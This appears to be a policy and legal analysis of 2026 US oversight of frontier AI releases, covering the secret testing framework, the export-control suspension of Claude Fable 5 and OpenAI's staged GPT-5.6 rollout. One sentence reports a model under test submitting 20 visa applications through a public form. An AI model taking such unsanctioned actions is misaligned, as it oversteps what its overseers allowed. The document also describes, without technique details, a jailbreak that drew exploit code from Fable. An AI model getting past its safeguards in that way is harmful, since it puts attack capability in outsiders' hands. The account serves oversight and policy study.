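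The remaining clauses limit what anyone can infer from this cooperation. Section 3(c) does not authorise compulsory licensing. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' other powers, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department used one of them to apply export controls to Claude Fable 5. Section 5(b) makes the arrangement depend on available funding, and section 5(c) gives developers no enforceable rights.

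### A framework that companies could read but not copy

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. A White House official said officials had met the deadline but would not say what the document contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July.

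On 4 August, officials presented the final text to a group of companies. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the attendees. The officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the text, so they have had to rely largely on memory. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that the government did not plan to publish the document.

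Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they describe a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The public cannot download a closed-source model, which runs on its developer's computers. The framework reportedly defines neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk". It also seems to go beyond the order, whose threshold depends only on cyber capability, and the reporting does not explain how the two definitions relate.

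Several parts of the administration would take part in the review. Officials would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log access in detail. They encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. This makes the results more relevant to the product customers will get, but leaves less time to fix anything the testers find. If they find a serious weakness ten days before launch, the developer has to either delay the release or rush the repair.

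The framework leaves out open models and expressly does not restrict them after release. This is a large security gap, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. There are practical reasons for this. The scheme relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios, and Chinese developers of open models have little reason to care about that. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for such models. His argument explains why a voluntary scheme cannot reach a laboratory in Beijing, but not why an American developer could not submit an open model for testing before publishing it.

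Some open-source developers dislike the exclusion for a different reason. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that they and smaller laboratories fear customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Their worry is plausible, even though testing a model does not amount to approving it.

### Who takes part

Five developers have announced testing agreements with CAISI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Three days after the June order, OpenAI also said it would let federal agencies assess its frontier models before release. Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order* (2026) calls OpenAI the first named laboratory to commit publicly to the order's process. Meta had not signed a testing agreement by 24 June, when Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement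 soon'* (2026) described the White House's efforts to get it to sign. Meta attended the August briefing, but attendance does not commit a company to submit its models.

It is harder to tell which tests have taken place under the new framework. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*), so it may have changed little for companies that CAISI was already testing. In June, before any framework existed, officials had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

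The clearest change concerns trusted partners. Anthropic used to decide for itself who could use Mythos, its cybersecurity model, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak. In August, CNBC reported that both companies now needed government approval for their partner lists through a federal programme called Gold Eagle (The Next Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). An official replied that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (Benzinga, *Trump Administration Seeks Control*).

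Both accounts could be partly right. The order provides for joint selection of partners and gives the government no veto, but a company that expects to need officials' goodwill for its next model may treat their objection to a partner as final. An official could still truthfully say the company made the decision.

The limits of voluntary participation became less clear again in October. A separate Axios article, *Scoop* (2026), had reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models caused before release. In a press statement on 9 October, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said companies must disclose security incidents to the government and fix them. Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. *Trump administration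 mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called reporting an obligation but named no penalty. Companies that want good relations with the government may still comply, but one that refused would have grounds to ask which law required it to report.

The accord that six companies signed in September adds private auditors to the government's testers. The companies also agreed to put minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, Stan reports. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, so a developer could hire an auditor on time and launch several models before an audit is complete.

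### The dispute over British testing

UK AISI has no agreement with UK regulators to rely on, and most of the leading developers are American. Its access to unreleased models depends on those companies and, visibly since September 2026, on the US government.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official explained that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If that is accurate, the United States had already been claiming the right to test new models first, and the British institute's access to earlier models had depended on American officials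 finishing their tests.

The White House's official reason was that it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is safer if fewer people have it until someone has repaired those flaws. However, if British testers have to wait until release and try the model like any other customer, the developer can no longer fix what they find before launch. They would also normally lack the version without safeguards.

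The US reversed its position within three weeks. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give the institute early access without displeasing the administration. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for this. He said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but declined to promise that the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

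His caution is reasonable. The companies had signed the Seoul commitments in Britain's presence, but a request from their own government was enough to interrupt the testing, and it resumed only after that government made a second decision. No published agreement gives the institute a right to early access that it could have invoked in September.

### What a test commits each side to

A developer that signs a testing agreement must give the government the access the agreement specifies. Nothing that has been made public requires the developer to fix a weakness, wait for test results or cancel a launch. Its main incentive to do these things is that the same government buys software, controls exports and will want to see its next model.

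The government's firmest obligations are to protect the model. Section 3(b) requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, including rules against misuse by insiders. These matter a great deal to a developer, which could lose its lead over competitors if someone stole a copy of an unreleased model. A developer may have a claim for breach if the protections are written into a signed contract, but section 5(c) suggests that it has no claim under the order if they appear only in the unpublished framework.

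Neither side promises anything about what happens after the test. When testers report that they found no way around a model's safeguards, they are describing what one group could do with one version in a limited number of days. Somebody else may find a way in the week after launch, when many thousands of people are trying. The report also doesn't cover questions the testers did not ask. It is useful evidence that a developer took care, but it does not guarantee that the model is safe.

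The hidden threshold makes planning even harder because the NSA's answer applies to a model only as it stands that day. If officials say in March that a half-trained model is not covered, further training may make it much better at hacking by June, and the developer would then need to ask again just as it is booking advertising and computing capacity for the launch. One source told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. That may work for the three or four companies that plainly are, but it gives a company slightly behind them little guidance.

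### The case for secrecy and the case against it

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself classified. Public test questions tend to end up in training data, so a high score may show only that a model has seen the answers. Foreign intelligence services would also learn from a published list of hacking tasks which attacks worry American officials most. And a developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it while keeping most of its dangerous abilities.

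Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, and they already hold security clearances, so they could look for errors without making the benchmark public. Officials would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, which is a drawback when the entire review lasts at most 30 days.

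Critics also doubt that the government has the staff to test models well in private. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to federal agencies and contradictory aims undermine trust in the administration's oversight of AI. Published evaluations would let outsiders judge the testing, and the pause in CAISI's reports removed one of the few sources they had. In the summer, five Democratic senators pressed the administration for details of what they called its "unpredictable approach".

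None of the security arguments requires officials to keep the procedure secret. In September, sources told Axios that companies still did not know how to engage the government before a release or who would review their models. Answering either question would help a small developer that missed the August meeting decide whether to volunteer for a review whose terms it has never seen, and would not help a hacker.

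## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 three days after launch

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after government testers in the United States and Britain had spent weeks attacking its safeguards. On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Much of the public account of those three days comes from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to the company, who contradict each other on important points.

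The controls covered two products built on the same model. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing.

### What officials said before the launch

The testers were looking for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks something specific. According to Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak. The company did not say how many hours each tester spent. It warned at launch that people would probably find some jailbreaks, because no developer knows how to prevent them all.

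It is less clear whether the government approved the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the planned date several times and that the government "did not object". Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's stronger claim that it had received "explicit approval" to deploy Fable.

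The first claim is easier to believe. It fits the weeks of joint testing, and the blogger Zvi noted in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that no one had contradicted it. No email or name of an approving official seems to have become public to support the second. Anthropic did not mention any approval in its 12 June statement, although it had every reason to. The company may have taken an official's encouraging remark in a meeting as permission.

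Officials do not claim to have asked for a delay. They told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. But the order gave the administration until August to design its testing framework, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow on 9 June. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources as saying the government had made clear that this release would be the order's first test case. If so, Anthropic knew that officials would be watching closely, but that does not mean they told it to wait.

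*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The dispute was over who could use an earlier Mythos model. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them about roughly 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

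The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over the telecommunications company's access a couple of weeks before imposing them. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off that access without any such threat. Relations were already poor because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the two sides failed to agree on limits to military use of Anthropic's models. Given that history, Anthropic would have been wise to ask for a written answer about Fable, though it might not have received one.

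### Amazon's report

Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. After the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed some of its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call he had scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

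Other reports differ on the details. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said that Amazon was responding to a request from the administration for feedback. The Financial Times, which Zvi quotes, reported that Jassy had raised broad concerns about frontier models rather than focusing on Anthropic. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. If the White House did ask Amazon to look for weaknesses, the government was still gathering evidence about a model that its own testers had just examined.

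Concern about Chinese access may also have influenced the decision. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about Fable. The suspicion may have concerned the same matter as the older dispute about the telecommunications company, which later reporting described in more detail.

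Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave the only explanation offered under public questioning. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House.

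### The 90-minute demand

On the morning of Friday 12 June, Bessent met National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials to discuss Fable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. But a senior White House official says in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) that officials turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate had failed. A person close to Anthropic replied that there was no begging, "just a declared 90 minute deadline".

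Both accounts could be partly true. A deadline set at 1 pm would have expired at 2:30 pm, but the letter imposing the controls did not arrive until 5:21 pm, so officials had almost three more hours to press Amodei to change his mind. An official's claim to Axios that the talks had already gone on for hours early on Friday is harder to accept, because a person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei at around noon. Officials may have spoken to others at the company before then.

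The 90-minute figure comes mostly from Anthropic's side. The Washington Post also reported it in a story that cited two people familiar with the discussions, according to FeedBagel's *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable*. The officials quoted in these reports stress how long they talked to Anthropic but do not directly deny setting the deadline.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. Amodei seems to have argued on the calls that the jailbreak was too narrow to justify withdrawing Fable. Officials who wanted the model offline that afternoon could easily have heard this as a refusal, even if he was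 willing to fix the jailbreak.

Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Zvi thought the government's technical case was baseless, but that for practical political reasons Anthropic should have taken Fable down and continued the argument afterwards.

That evening Amodei told Lutnick that the controls meant Anthropic could not keep the model available. "That's the point," Lutnick answered, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Zvi quotes. Users lost access by about 10 pm.

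### Why an export control reached users in the United States

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS had already sent such letters to Nvidia about exports to China.

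The procedure has few internal checks. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said that BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an "is informed" letter. No other department reviewed Anthropic's case, although several senior officials from outside the Commerce Department had joined the calls.

The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

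The letter applied to people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If an American company shows the secret design of a jet engine to a French engineer in its Ohio office, the law treats the disclosure as an export to France, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents. Under the Commerce Department's approach, a French student using Fable in Boston and Anthropic's own employees from abroad were in the same position as the engineer.

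Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking connections from other countries would not have stopped the student in Boston. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic disabled both models for all users. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

America's allies lost access too. According to reports quoted by Zvi, British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British people and companies, and the US refused. The letter's wording also covered the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

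### Doubts about the legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which concerns military intelligence. Harvard Law Review objects that this section deals with users from specified countries, including Russia and China, while the letter covered foreigners from all countries. The letter also did not specify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

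It is also uncertain whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets a copy of the model. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because they had not traditionally covered it.

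The government could answer that some of a model's outputs might themselves count as controlled technology, for instance if they help someone build hacking tools. It could also argue that a foreign laboratory could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which would give it some of the benefits of having a copy of the original. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

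Anthropic negotiated, which was probably the quicker way to get Fable back. It could have tried serving foreign users from American computers on the theory that this was not an export, but would have risked prosecution if a court disagreed. The customer lawsuit filed on 23 June raised the question whether access is an export, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

### How serious was the bypass?

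Officials described the problem as grave. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to it, and Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof". Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

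There is a reasonable argument for acting even if Amazon's test revealed nothing dangerous. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the general public without strong safeguards. If someone bypasses the safeguards to do something harmless, officials cannot be sure that the same method won't also allow something harmful. Fable was also available to hundreds of millions of people, so waiting for a full investigation carried some risk.

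Anthropic replied that Amazon had not reached anything worse. The company had deliberately set the safeguards to also block many harmless requests, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from the dangerous abilities. It said the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work within this safety margin. Less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable was removed.

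Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the model had done what security teams need it to do.

Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and chose to share the report with Moussouris, so neither is fully independent. Its description of the bypass also changed a little. On 12 June it mentioned a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities, but it did not say until 30 June that the model had written exploit code in one case. Still, Anthropic gave outsiders specific claims to check, while the government published no technical evidence. The public record therefore favours Anthropic's account of how serious the bypass was, though the National Security Agency may have had evidence it could not release.

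Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence and no written details. This criticism is fair given the order's large consequences, because a company cannot easily fix or dispute a flaw that officials will not describe. But Amazon had told Anthropic about the finding, and by Friday evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive.

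CAISI later tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI does not seem to have published its own account. If Anthropic's account is accurate, government experts thought highly of the same safeguards that other officials had found inadequate. Both views could be right, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but they suggest that officials had no shared standard for how serious a flaw was acceptable.

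### The return of Mythos and then Fable

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Duncan (2026) reported that two days later a bipartisan group of House members asked the administration to explain its action and say whether other companies should expect similar treatment. The government had still given no official explanation.

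Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, then met Lutnick and other senior officials. People familiar with the talks said that Amodei stayed in the background and that this helped reduce friction (Fortune, 2026). An official had earlier told reporters that Anthropic "screwed us", so the choice of negotiator may have mattered nearly as much as the technical fix.

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5. He wrote in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic could again provide Mythos to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The annex covered about 100 US government agencies and companies, according to Capacity. Lutnick kept the right to change the list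 "at any time".

The controls on Fable stayed in place for another four days. Mythos came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could name every organisation that would use it and could not do this for Fable.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations with the main model and blocks those that look dangerous. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the fix for a flaw that Anthropic considered minor inconveniences Fable's customers.

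On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Officials had reportedly insisted earlier on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. They eventually accepted a fix for one known bypass technique and promises about Anthropic's future conduct.

### What each side promised

Anthropic published four commitments on the day the government lifted the controls. Lutnick set out his own conditions in a letter to the company, which DW and Cybersecurity News (2026) describe. The two lists overlap:

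| Subject | Anthropic's published commitments | Conditions in Lutnick's letter |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Give government partners early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | Work with the government on release protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models |
| Security problems | Investigate significant jailbreaks and misuse quickly, notify officials, and share new safeguards for testing | Look for security risks proactively, deal with them, and report malicious activity |
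| Research | Provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint work | None reported |
| Industry standards | Work with the government and competitors on a shared, voluntary standard | None reported |

The published commitments leave Anthropic considerable freedom. It promised to let officials test certain models before broad release, but it did not promise to wait for their approval or to cancel a launch if the results are bad. It also did not specify how many days of access they would get. The release protocols might be stricter, but the reports do not describe their contents.

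Neither list mentions a fine for breaking a promise, but Lutnick reserved the power to require licences again if Anthropic fails to meet its obligations or if circumstances change. For a company that has just lost its best product for two and a half weeks, this is far more threatening than the $1 million penalty in California's frontier AI law. The change in circumstances could include events outside Anthropic's control, such as another company discovering a new jailbreak.

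The government gave much less in return. It ended the licence requirement, but the reported terms do not oblige it to give Anthropic written reasons, or time to make repairs, before acting again. It also did not commit to a test for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify action. Instead, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

Other developers also had to work out what the episode meant for them. An administration official told Axios in June that existing models from other companies were less capable than Mythos and did not pose the same threat, but any model at its level or above would have to go through the administration. The path in the June order is officially voluntary, but in July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they did not follow it.

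### Could Anthropic have relied on the government's silence?

An American court would have been unlikely to hold the government to its earlier silence. Estoppel almost never works against the federal government, and a company can't rely on a failure to object as though it were a statement. The alleged "explicit approval" would have made a better case, but if an official gave it orally, Anthropic would have faced the same difficulty as the health care provider in *Heckler*. Even written approval might have helped the company more in the press than in court.

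The fair notice rule would not have helped Anthropic much either, because the Commerce Department restricted only what the company could do from then on. It did not seek penalties for the three days in which foreigners had used Fable.

Anthropic's best complaint would have been that the government had changed its position. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the White House had chosen a voluntary framework and disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days earlier. But the order also preserved departments' existing powers. Export control decisions are mostly exempt from the law that normally requires agencies to consider how people relied on their earlier positions, so a court might never have weighed what Anthropic had spent on the launch.

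### What the testing achieved

Pre-launch testing gave good evidence that Fable had no easy-to-find universal jailbreak, and Anthropic reported that none had turned up by 30 June. Whether a model has a universal jailbreak matters more for public safety than whether testers caught every narrow one. CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic probably made it easier to evaluate the new safeguards in June, since the two already had an agreement and knew how to work together.

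But Amazon's researchers found their bypass within about two days of the launch, and it is not known whether the government's testers had missed it or had seen something similar and considered it harmless. If they had seen something similar, a written record of that judgment could have been very useful to Anthropic on 12 June as evidence for Bessent and Lutnick that government experts already knew about this kind of weakness.

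The people who tested Fable were also not the ones who decided to suspend it. CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, but only BIS can impose export controls, and the officials on Friday's calls came mainly from the White House, the Treasury and Commerce's leadership. The UK AI Security Institute had no say. A good relationship with the testers therefore gave Anthropic limited protection against officials who had been angry about Mythos since May.

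To issue the export control letter, BIS did not have to show that Anthropic had skipped a test, hidden a result or broken the June order. Even a developer that had given the government the full 30 days of access could have received the same letter.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned in Nolan's article that the action could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. It may discourage outside researchers even more, since the report that led to the shutdown came from Amazon, where some employees later joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. A researcher who finds a small flaw in the next model may hesitate to report it if officials might respond by taking the whole product offline.

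## Informal requests to delay or stage a release

Twelve days after the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, OpenAI told its staff that it would hold back its next model. The Trump administration had asked it to do this, though no one had issued an order.

An official may informally ask a company to wait a few weeks before a release, or to launch to fewer people at first. The company can refuse without breaking any law. The official then has to drop the matter or use a formal power, which usually means giving reasons and perhaps defending them in court. Both sides know which formal powers the official has. For example, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked Meta to pause its AI training in 2024, it could have ordered Meta to stop.

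Each side may prefer a request to an order. Officials do not have to prove anything, and they can ask for things that no statute lets them demand. The company can negotiate over dates and customers, and it avoids a public finding that its product is dangerous. If the company agrees, however, outsiders can seldom tell whether it was convinced by the officials' reasons or yielded to their power.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

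Only weeks earlier, on 3 June, OpenAI had announced that its chief executive, Sam Altman, would urge Congress not to make developers obtain government approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). He would instead ask for more money for the Commerce Department's testing.

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic withdrew Fable. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. The source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict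 a model before launch.

On Wednesday 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had sent Anthropic the export control letter. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* describes the call as a warning not to release it without the agencies' approval, which would be stronger than a request.

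Altman told staff the same day that a limited preview was the best way to reach a wide release soon, The Information reported. In a memo on Thursday he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

The preview began on Friday 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to admit 20 partners, with Amazon's Bedrock platform as one means of access. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names. OpenAI described the procedure more mildly than Altman had in his memo. It said it would share names with the government, which would give feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

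OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the launch at the government's request. It called this a short-term step and argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. Altman wrote on X that he had no objection to extensive safety testing, but "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted by teiss).

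OpenAI also published test results that made the model look less alarming. Sol, the most powerful version, found bugs in the web browsers Chromium and Firefox and produced building blocks for an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. It stayed below the "critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. But the company conceded that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, which gave officials some reason for caution.

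### "No such permission is required or granted"

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." Both accounts could be right, since OpenAI had waited for permission although no law required it.

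GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but he did not describe any (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Without a list of the changes, outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made the model safer. Altman expected the next release to go more smoothly. He also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*).

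It is also hard to tell whether officials have handled later frontier models the same way. The White House had still not published its testing framework when Conner (2026) examined it in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October. No other developer seems to have announced a preview in which the government approved each customer. But officials have continued to make informal requests. In September, for example, they asked OpenAI and Anthropic to temporarily keep new models from British testers.

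Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, complained in late June of "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Any such moratorium ended quickly, as Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6.

### Tim Wu's defence of threats

Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, argues that official threats can be the better choice in a fast-changing industry, though most legal scholars regard them as a way of dodging proper procedure. He counts warning letters, speeches and private meetings as threats if they warn of possible action over something a company is doing or planning, but he excludes studies and expressions of opinion. Lutnick's call would count if he gave the warning that Tom's Hardware reports.

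Wu thinks that without informal methods, an agency facing a new technology has two poor options. It can write a binding rule that may last for years even though officials barely understood the subject when they wrote it, or it can do nothing while the industry takes shape without public oversight. He finds informal methods much harder to justify in settled industries.

One of his examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Powell told the industry to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' freedom to reach applications of their choice. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. Madison River paid $15,000 to end the investigation and admitted no wrongdoing.

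In *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, Brito (2014) finds the same story alarming because Powell had announced the freedoms on his own authority. The FCC later enforced a policy based on them against Comcast, a much larger company, which went to court. In 2010 the judges held that the FCC had no power to enforce the policy on Comcast's internet service, so the law may never have supported the demand that Madison River paid to settle.

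Brito also argues that agencies have more options than the two Wu presents, a premature rule or doing nothing. They can open a public inquiry, hold workshops or, if the matter is urgent, issue an emergency rule.

The GPT-5.6 request meets Wu's conditions unusually well. The June executive order was three weeks old, the framework it called for did not yet exist, and officials were dealing with hacking abilities they had only recently encountered. But they could still have published a page of reasons. Wu's argument also weakened in August, when the administration finished its framework, because uncertainty about the technology does not explain why companies outside the briefings cannot read the procedure.

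### The missing record

An informal request to delay a release may be made only by phone, so a court may have no document to examine, as it normally would with a formal order. American courts generally review only final agency decisions, so a company that has agreed to a request has little to challenge, and its customers have even less.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do before releasing a model as capable as Mythos. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* raises the possibility that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor launch, but gives no evidence that this has happened. Without published criteria or reasons, it would be very hard for a company to prove such favouritism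 and hard for an honest official to disprove it.

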